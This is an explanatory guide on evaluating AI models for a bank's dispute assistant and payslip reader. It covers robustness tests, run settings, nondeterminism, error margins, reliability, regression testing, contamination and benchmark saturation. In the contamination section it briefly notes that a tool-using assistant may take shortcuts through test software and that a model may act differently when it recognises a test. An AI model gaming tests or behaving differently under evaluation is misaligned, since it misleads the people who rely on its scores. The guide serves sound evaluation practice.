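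That score depends on how hard the software searches. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right. A quick search finds harmful changes for 150 of them, leaving an accuracy of 80%. With the same model and the same limit on image changes, a longer search with more steps and starting points finds them for 650, leaving 30%. Any search can miss harmful changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new defences often quickly fell to new attacks.

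A useful report therefore gives the size and type of the budget, the search method, the number of steps and whether the software had access to the model's internals. The bank must also repeat the search for each new version, because changes that fooled the old model may not fool the new one. Corruption tests can't replace this search, because a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to designed changes, according to research cited in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). Even a perfect score would not cover the bank's most obvious threat, a customer who edits the net pay before taking the photograph.

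### What the testing products run

Several of the products described earlier cover images, though their makers give little detail about the metrics. Deepchecks' open-source vision package can report a confusion matrix and mean average precision, and it looks for groups of images, such as dark ones, on which a model does badly. Citadel Lens has a similar feature that searches for regions of the data the model has not learned.

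Giskard says its Vision module automatically searches for performance problems, biases and ethical concerns in image classification, object detection and landmark detection (finding points such as the corners of the eyes). Giskard introduced the module in its older library, so the bank should check whether it works with version 3.

Resaro's vision modules include vehicle detection and vision-language models, but the company gives no metrics or pass marks for them. It also invites customers to adjust metrics and thresholds in response to real-time feedback. This is sensible while the bank is setting up its tests, but not after it has seen the final scores.

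### Models that read images and text

A vision-language model takes images and text, so the bank could use one to read payslips without a separate box detector. Recent studies have adapted corruption tests to these models.

Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tried to match the corruptions to the model's use. Their open-source tool, DeepBench, gives a language model a description of the use and a fixed list of corruptions to choose from. For each of six uses, they asked GPT-4o ten times and kept the corruptions that appeared in most answers. GPT-4o chose clouds for satellite images and never chose rain for medical ones. Its choices followed all the researchers' rules about which corruptions suit which uses, but the rules covered only obvious cases.

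DeepBench can also measure robustness without reference answers, by counting how often a corruption changes the model's prediction. In most of the tests, accuracy fell as this label-flip rate rose, with correlations between −0.75 and −1. But like LatticeFlow's paraphrase test, the label-flip rate measures only consistency.

Koddenbrock and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, three models that match an image to the closest of several text labels. In the driving test, ALIGN was more accurate than CLIP on clean images (0.86 against 0.74), but its relative robustness depended on the metric. With CLIP's score set to 1, ALIGN's mCE was 1.05 (slightly worse), its relative corruption error was 10.39 (about ten times worse) and its flip rate was 0.91 (slightly better). The relative corruption error is probably so large because it divides ALIGN's loss of accuracy on corrupted images by CLIP's,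 which was very small.

The paper's label "medical diagnosis" could mislead a reader who looks only at the scores, because the model only has to identify which of eight kinds of scan an image shows, such as a knee X-ray or a mammogram. The baseline also seems to change between tables, since CLIP ViT-L/14 has an accuracy of 0.97 on the medical images in one and 0.85 in another. Scores divided by different baselines are not comparable, even if the baselines have the same name.

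*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 corruptions at five severities to the images in two sets of questions, one about text in photographs and one about objects. It tested only LLaVA 1.5, already an old model. On clean images, the model answered 57.5% of the text questions and 62.5% of the object questions correctly. Zoom blur reduced the text score to about 49% at the mildest setting and 45% at the strongest, while changes in brightness had little effect on either score. The strongest glass blur reduced the text score only to 56% but the object score to below 50%.

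Newer models seem more sensitive to glass blur. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models on images altered in 133 ways, varying both the kind and strength of change. On a general set of picture questions, mild glass blur lowered the scores of nine models by an average of 8.1 percentage points, whereas severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Flipping the picture vertically did more harm than 39 of the 42 strongest graded corruptions.

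Saxena and colleagues also ran the questions without images. On a harder set of academic questions, the images raised accuracy by only 7 to 17 points. A model that hardly uses the image will look robust when the image is blurred. To correct for this, the researchers divided each drop in accuracy by the accuracy gained from having the image. The bank can run a similar test by sending blank photographs to its payslip reader. If the model returns a plausible net pay, the amount is made up.

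*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) is the study closest to the bank's task. OCR, or optical character recognition, converts images of text into text. The benchmark has 812 questions that require a model to read an image and reason about it. 482 use documents, receipts, handwriting and similar material, and 330 use charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Cheng, Wu and Chang tested 18 systems under five types of corruption, each at three severities. They measured how much of its accuracy on uncorrupted images each system kept, both on average and under the worst of the 15 conditions.

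The ranking of two models could reverse under their worst conditions. On charts, tables and diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 78% on clean images and Gemini 3 Flash scored 72%, but under their worst conditions Qwen fell to 49% and Gemini to 62%. Across all the systems, worst-case retention averaged 0.83 for documents and similar images but 0.68 for charts, tables and diagrams. The lower figure is relevant to payslips because most of them are tables. A system with low accuracy can still have high retention. One that extracted the text and then passed it to GPT-5.1 kept 98% of its accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams, but that accuracy was only 26%.

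Cheng and colleagues chose corruptions to reveal differences between models, not to imitate real damage. In a pilot with six models, glass blur removed an average of 44.5% of clean accuracy, while slight rotation removed 14%, glare 12% and darkening 6%. The researchers left the last three out of the final benchmark, although they are probably the most common faults in customers' photographs. Real photographs also often have several faults at once. When the researchers combined pixelation with snow in a small test of GPT-5.1, accuracy fell by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of the drops from each alone. Other pairs lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate drops, so the bank can't predict the effect of a dark, blurred photograph from separate tests of darkness and blur.

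Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *PCRI*, compared 19 models' performance on whole images and on smaller patches of them, and found that irrelevant backgrounds still worsened the performance of most leading models. The bank could test for this by cropping a sample of photographs to the edges of the payslip. If accuracy rises, it should crop every photograph before the model reads it.

### Does simulated damage predict real trouble?

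The evidence is divided, partly because researchers have measured different things. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some with artificially altered images and others with unaltered images from new sources. They argued that accuracy on new images is a poor measure of robustness, because models that are more accurate on the old images are usually more accurate on the new ones too. They therefore used effective robustness, ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracy on the old and new images, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new images typical of models that score acc₁ on the old ones. If models that score 90% on the old images typically score 80% on the new ones, a model that scores 90% and 83% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

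Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a freshly collected version of the ImageNet test set, correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. These 2020 results cover older networks. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped against several kinds of natural change, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

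*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models. The researchers tested models trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They used artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.76.

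The correlations for individual conditions give less support to that conclusion. Performance in artificial snow correlated strongly with performance in real snow (0.87), but the correlation was weak between artificial and real fog (0.35) and between changes in brightness and real night (0.27). Agnihotri and colleagues also compared raw scores, so part of the overall correlation may only reflect that better models do better everywhere, an effect Taori and colleagues removed. The two studies are compatible. Tests with artificial corruptions can help a buyer pick the better of two models, but they are weak evidence that the chosen model will work at night. Hofmeijer and Fokkinga (2026) point out in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that object detectors often do worse when the weather, the setting or the look of the objects changes, so it matters for them too whether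 artificial tests predict real performance.

*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) compared simulated document scans with real ones. The paper's question-answering system did much worse on poor scans than on clean files. To find out why, the paper simulated poor scans by turning clean files into grey, low-resolution images with a stamp across each page. With the OCR program Tesseract reading the pages, the answer score fell from 0.825 to 0.244, so the simulation exposed the failure. But the simulated damage was milder than the real damage. Common words such as "the" made up 35% of the text in the clean files, 24% of what Tesseract read from the simulated scans and only 15% of what it read from the real ones.

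The bank can make the same comparison with a few hundred real customer photographs, for which staff have typed in the correct net pay. If the payslip reader scores 93% on the simulated photographs and 85% on the real ones, the simulation is missing something, and the bank can look for it in the real photographs that were misread. The simulated set is still useful for checking each new version of the model, but the bank should base its launch decision on the 85%.

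## Running the suite and stating how uncertain the scores are

Suppose the bank's assistant scores 94% on the dispute questions on Monday and 91% on Thursday, and nobody remembers changing anything. A setting may have changed unnoticed, or the difference may be chance. To find out, the bank needs a record of both runs and an estimate of how much the score varies when nothing changes.

### Settings to fix and record

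| Setting | What to record | How it can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version, not "latest" | The supplier may replace the model behind an unchanged name |
| Provider | The company and interface that serve the model | Providers may shorten replies, drop requests or run a compressed copy |
| Prompt template | The full text, including standing instructions | Wording affects the content and format of replies |
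| Temperature | Its value, with any other sampling settings | Higher values make the choice of words more random |
| Reasoning effort | The level and the limit on output length | More effort usually helps, but a low limit can cut off the answer |
| Filters | Which ones were on | A blocked reply usually counts as a wrong answer |
| Trials | Runs per item and how the tool combines them | The best of five runs beats the average of five |
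| Scorer | Versions of the items, reference answers, metric code and judge | A corrected reference can turn a wrong answer into a right one |
| Logs | Every input, reply, error and verdict | Logs don't move the score, but they show why it moved |

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four testing libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each library uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. But scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings, so 198 questions were too few to show whether the prompt or the temperature mattered.

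The choice of provider mattered more. Several companies may serve the same open model, and Epoch AI got different scores from different providers for every model it tried. Some providers cut replies short, and some rejected requests. Epoch AI counted the rejected requests as wrong answers in this experiment. These faults were more common with newer models. Providers tend to fix them over time, so a model may score better a few months after its release even if the model itself hasn't changed.

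In one case, the reasoning-effort setting got lost between OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester would have recorded "high" in good faith, so it is worth checking the logs to see whether the model writes more at higher effort.

Filters and length limits can lower a score even when the model knows the answer. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, reports that the errors remaining in its version 4.0 are largely refusals and replies that ran past the length limit. The bank should test with its filters on, because its customers will use the model that way, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

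Correcting the test can change scores even more. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (*Benchmarks as Software*). After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.958). A supplier that compares a score from before the fixes with one from after could therefore report a large improvement in a product it hasn't changed.

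An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits on memory and processor use than with the strictest limits. Without limits, fewer tasks crashed, and the agent could also use methods that need more memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the set-ups match.

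The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with a small run to catch bugs before paying for the full one. It also recommends numbering each version of the suite and labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, because someone may otherwise mistake a debugging run for the final result.

### Why replies vary even at temperature zero

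At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same question should get the same reply every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different replies when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

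The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The bank's question might share a batch with three others at night and with fifty at noon. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

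A fixed random seed doesn't solve this problem because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Besides the batch, the number of graphics processors and the precision of the arithmetic also affect the output, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found.

When Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The bank could do this if it ran an open model on its own servers, but replies would be slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. If the bank rents a model from a provider, it will probably have to accept some variation and measure it.

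Scores can vary widely between runs on long tasks, where small differences build up. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at software problems. Scores based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, so a reported improvement of 2 points could easily be noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier, because this changes the system being tested. Suppose the assistant, at the temperature customers will get, answers one yes/no question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, an average of 75%. At temperature 0, it would always give its more probable answer and score 100% on both. The bank should test at the temperature it will use and run each question several times.

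### Margins of error

Even a perfectly repeatable assistant would have scored somewhat differently on another sample of questions. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error gives the typical size of this difference:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of items. FMEval uses 100 items by default, although library users can change this with the `num_records` setting. If the assistant gets 90 of 100 right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 6 points, so it runs from 84% to 96%. Halving that margin takes four times as many items.

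*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this method can fail with fewer than a few hundred items. It obviously fails when the assistant gets 100 out of 100, because the standard error is then 0, which would mean the assistant never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, works better for small samples. For 90 out of 100, it runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. For the bank's 188 out of 200, it runs from 89.8% to 96.5%, so the true accuracy of the assistant that failed the 95% threshold may be slightly above it.

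A model that passes every item in a test can still fail on other items. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is roughly 3/n. A test of 100 items without a failure is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 300 bad replies among the bank's 10,000 dispute questions a year. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 items without a failure, or about 47,000 items if one failed. Running the same 100 questions 300 times wouldn't support that claim, because it gives no information about other questions.

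Reports with many metrics are also more likely to raise false alarms. Suppose the bank checks for changes on 20 independent metrics, each of which has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The bank can lower each metric's chance to 0.25%, which brings the total down to about 5% but makes real faults harder to detect. Or it can keep the 5% chance and use new questions to retest any metric that raises an alarm. In practice many metrics overlap, as exact match and F1 do when they score the same replies, so the chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower than 64%.

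### Related questions and paired comparisons

The standard error formula assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the bank's staff reached 200 items by writing 40 disputes in five wordings each. If the assistant misunderstands a dispute, it will probably fail several of the wordings, so the 200 items contain less information than 200 independent ones would. The design effect measures this loss. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of items per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how closely results within a group agree. With five items per group and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 200 items then give as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the usual margin of error for a score of 94% grows from 3.3 points to 5.7.

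Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Using more questions doesn't necessarily remove this effect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared leading models on 12,032 exam questions in MMLU-Pro, and grouping the questions by subject still changed which differences between neighbouring models were large enough to trust.

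When the bank compares two versions of its assistant, it can get a more precise answer by giving both the same questions and comparing the results item by item. A fall from 188 right answers to 171 is clear without this pairing, but a fall to 180 is not. If the bank treats the two scores as independent, the second drop is 4 percentage points with a margin of error of 5.3, so it could be due to chance.

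Suppose the item-by-item comparison shows that the new version broke 10 answers and fixed 2. The other 188 items came out the same, so they don't add noise to the comparison. The margin shrinks to about 3.3 points, which is less than the 4-point drop, so the drop now looks real. An exact test supports the same conclusion, because a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time if breaking and fixing were equally likely. If the new version had instead broken 20 answers and fixed 12, the total scores would be the same, but the result would be inconclusive.

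Asking each question several times also reduces uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If a tester compares only their total scores, a gap must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging removes only the randomness in the models' answers, and the choice of questions also involves luck, so Wang criticises benchmark reports that present the spread between repeated runs as the whole margin of error.

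### Accuracy on this test and accuracy on questions like these

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) builds on this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalised accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the bank ran its 200 questions 50 times each, it would know its benchmark accuracy almost exactly. But those 200 questions would still be its only evidence about what next month's customers will ask, and the launch decision depends on those customers.

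The two kinds of accuracy need different margins of error. According to NIST's *New Report*, the usual calculation gives a valid margin for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when it is unclear whether they would differ on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, which is common in other sciences. Like the educational-testing model that Desai and colleagues used, it assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each question, but it also treats the test questions as a sample from a larger pool. It uses all the answers to estimate the abilities, the difficulties and how much the difficulties vary, then calculates how well each AI model would do on the whole pool.

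Tests of the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite) gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to simple averages, but often with narrower margins of error. The extra precision depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies. Testers should check these assumptions, since a statistical model that fits the data badly can give a misleadingly narrow margin.

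The method also shows where a model's errors come from. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, they did much better on some questions than on others but were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question. When they judged whether arguments were valid, their results varied less between questions and more between attempts. Only the first pattern would let the bank pick out the hard questions in advance and send them to staff.

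### Reliability across repeated runs

The Princeton researchers who asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate test objective have measured it in detail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness is how much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
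- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

Evaluators can measure the consistency of outcomes by running each task several times, finding the share of successes p, calculating (2p − 1)² and averaging the results over all tasks. Suppose two assistants are both right 80% of the time. One always answers the same eight questions out of ten correctly and always fails the other two, so it scores 1. The other has an 80% success rate on every question and scores 0.36. An assistant that is always wrong also scores 1, so this metric is useful only alongside accuracy. It also overstates the consistency of erratic systems when there are few runs. With five runs per task, a system that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2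 on average instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available.

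Over those two years accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gain in reliability was moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures.

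Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which would worry a bank. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They tested only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and used a language model to judge the safety violations.

The bank can calculate its own simple reliability figure by running the suite five times and counting the questions the assistant answers correctly every time. If the assistant had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, it would get only about 59% of them right all five times (0.9⁵). That figure matters if five customers with the same dispute should all get the right answer. In red-teaming, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, since an attacker who can keep trying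 needs only one success.

### Setting a threshold that allows for uncertainty

The bank decided that the assistant must be right at least 95% of the time to handle disputes alone. If the bank passes any version that scores at least 95% on 200 questions, a version whose true accuracy is slightly below 95% will pass almost half the time. A safer rule is to require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 95%. With a one-sided 95% interval, the assistant needs at least 196 right answers out of 200, and a version whose true accuracy is exactly 95% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

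This rule also rejects many good versions. An assistant with a true accuracy of 97% would get 196 or more right only about 28% of the time. To give such an assistant an 80% chance of passing, the bank needs about 630 independent questions. The bank should do this calculation before writing the suite, because a suite that is too small will mostly cause delays and arguments.

The report should also have a third verdict besides pass and fail. A score of 188 out of 200 doesn't show whether the assistant reaches 95%. "Not shown to reach 95%" is more accurate than "fail", and the risk officer can see from it that more questions might settle the matter. Until they do, the bank can keep sending disputes to staff.

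### Regression testing

Fixed suites work best for finding regressions. The 200 questions don't have to represent every customer for the bank to see that a new version fails questions the old one answered correctly. A scorer that is a little too strict will usually be just as strict with both versions, although a judge model may treat them differently. The bank could proceed as follows:

1. Run the current version several times on different days and at different hours to learn how much its score normally varies. Anthropic has noticed that agents' pass rates change with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect formally.
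2. For each proposed change, run the old and new versions at the same time with the same settings. Last month's score is a poor baseline, because the provider may have changed something since.
3. Compare the versions item by item, both overall and within important slices such as stolen cards.
4. Run the newly failed items again before blocking the release. Some will have failed by chance and will pass next time.
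5. Keep a short list of answers that must never be wrong, such as the dispute deadline, and judge each one separately. If an answer is wrong one time in ten, a single run will probably miss the fault, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of catching it.

Each confirmed customer complaint can become a new test item, so the same mistake doesn't return unnoticed. But every change to the items makes old and new scores harder to compare. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired some tasks, removed those that had become too easy and changed the time and memory limits, so an agent's score on it can't be compared directly with its score on 3.0.

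The bank can compare scores across such a gap by running the same assistant on both versions of the suite. When its dispute period changes in January, the bank should update the reference answers, give the suite a new version number and run December's assistant on it before testing a replacement. December's assistant will fail the deadline questions if it still has the old terms, but any other change in its score must come from the new suite or from chance.

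## Checking whether a high score means what it seems to mean

Suppose a supplier shows a bank a model that scored 97% on a public benchmark, over several runs and with a narrow margin of error. The margin accounts for chance variation in which questions were asked and how the model replied, but the score could still be inflated because the model saw the answers in training, or because the supplier tried thirty versions and reported the best.

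Contamination and saturation mainly affect public benchmarks, which developers can read and aim for. With a private suite, the greater risk comes from the bank's own engineers, who will adjust the assistant until it passes. An assistant that can use tools may also find shortcuts through the test software. On any suite, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Questions the model has already seen

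Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, which can include benchmarks and their solutions. A model can then score well by remembering answers it could not have worked out.

*CoEval* (2026) reproduced the effect on purpose by training a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. With so few new questions, the 7-point gap between the models could be luck, but the small model's 26-point fall is too large to be chance. GPT-4o mini fell by only 3.5 points, so the new questions were probably not much harder. Testers who compare old and new questions need a reference model such as GPT-4o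 mini, because harder questions would lower every model's score.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words, often 13 in a row, that also appear in test items. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that the contamination status of these models can often be truthfully reported only as "unknown". The search also misses reworded test items. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which training on such items raised a fairly small model's score to GPT-4's level. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that deleting the original questions doesn't solve the problem either, because solution fragments, forum discussions and text generated by other models may still point to the answers.

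Testers without the training data can check a model's replies for signs that it has memorized test items. In slot guessing, they hide part of an item that nobody could work out from the rest, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a single correct guess is weak evidence that a model has memorized an item.

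A newly written question can also have an answer that the model saw in training. *Benchmark Contamination* gives the example of a test that asks a model to predict which gene causes a disease from the evidence available at some past date. If researchers found the gene before the model's training ended, the model can recall it instead of predicting it. A search for copied text would not detect this, because the question is new.

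This kind of contamination could affect the bank even though its test questions are private. Its card terms are on its website, so the model may have learned an old version in training and may answer from memory instead of reading the document it retrieves. The bank can check by changing the dispute period to 117 days in a test copy of the terms and seeing whether the assistant replies "117 days".

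A public benchmark can lose most of its value through contamination. SWE-bench Verified, published by OpenAI in August 2024, contains 500 Python problems taken from GitHub, where the original fixes are also public. Epoch AI rates its contamination risk as high. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one.

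### Private test sets and NIST's new programme

The obvious remedy is to keep the test items secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a programme that does this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers give NIST a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs them on this data in a closed environment and scores them all with the same metrics. Participation is voluntary.

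The first three tasks all use vision-language models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the number of trials and the metric for each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* describes what the model has to do:

- Quantum dots are tiny structures that can trap single electrons. The model looks at part of a measurement chart and gives the probabilities that it shows two dots, one or none. There are 641 trials, scored by mean squared error. If the chart shows two dots and the model answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.047.
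- In the genome task, the model sees an image of a small region of the genome and a description of some variants in it, and decides whether all of them were identified correctly. There are 10,000 trials. The metric averages the two error rates (rejecting correct sets and accepting faulty ones), so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%.
- In the public-safety task, the model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency or similar event. There are 3,000 trials. The metric again combines the two error rates but gives them different weights, since a missed fire may cost more than a false alarm.

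NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of testing. The road map from NIST (2026) has four undated phases that should eventually lead to hundreds of tests. The programme launched with results from a single model, listed as "Example Model 1", so there was nothing to compare it with. NIST plans a public leaderboard that shows the uncertainty of each score.

The bank can't rely on AITE to choose a payslip reader, because NIST warns that results on AITE's few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data. The bank could offer its own payslip dataset, but in the early phases NIST will select data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests, and it will publish the results.

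Outsiders can't check private test questions for mistakes. The supplier also receives the questions when the bank tests a model on the supplier's servers, so the contract should forbid training on them. It helps to keep some questions that the bank has never sent to anyone.

### Tests that have become too easy

A saturated benchmark can't help anyone choose between the leading models, even if every score is legitimate. BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions that FMEval still includes for testing question answering, has been saturated for years. Google's T5 model scored 91.2% on it in 2019, compared with 89% for people, according to the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that includes BoolQ.

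Suppose two newer models score 91% and 93% on FMEval's default sample of 100 BoolQ questions. If the bank compares only the totals, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. A larger sample would shrink that margin, but some of the models' "errors" may be faults in the reference answers, and more questions of the same quality won't remove those. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

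Saturation is common even in recent benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so choosing a new benchmark gives only modest protection. A benchmark can also be saturated well below 100%, if the best models all score around 80%, for example.

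FrontierMath shows how quickly a hard test can become easy for models. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 with hundreds of original, unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the three easier of the benchmark's four tiers. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Keeping the problems unpublished reduces the risk of contamination, but scores can still rise because models get better at mathematics.

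SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, is following the same course. OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination speeds up saturation and affects which questions remain useful. Easy items are more likely to have spread across the web, so most of the remaining information comes from a few hard items that models haven't seen. Testers can score these hard items separately, but with only 20 of them, each answer changes the score by 5 percentage points.

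Saturation doesn't matter for the bank's launch decision, and a suite with very high scores will still reveal a regression. But if two candidate models each get 196 of 200 questions right, the bank will have to write harder questions about disputes, or choose between the models based on price, speed and consistency.

### Choosing what to report, and tuning to the test

A score also becomes misleading when people decide what to report after seeing the results. Suppose the bank passes any version that gets at least 190 of 200 questions right, and a version's true accuracy is 94%. That version has a 34% chance of passing. If engineers try ten equally good versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or 98%. In practice, similar versions will tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers the chance, but it stays well above 34%.

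The best-known dispute about selection involves Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the ones they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

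The companies whose models appeared most often also collected the most data about what visitors ask and like. To measure how much this data helped, the researchers trained a model on different amounts of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up most of the training data. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

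LMArena, the company behind the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and that the paper's simulation of the advantage was flawed. It argued that its policy on private testing was public and that submitting more models than another company gives no unfair advantage. It also pointed out that it publishes scores only for publicly released models, so companies can't simply report their highest test score.

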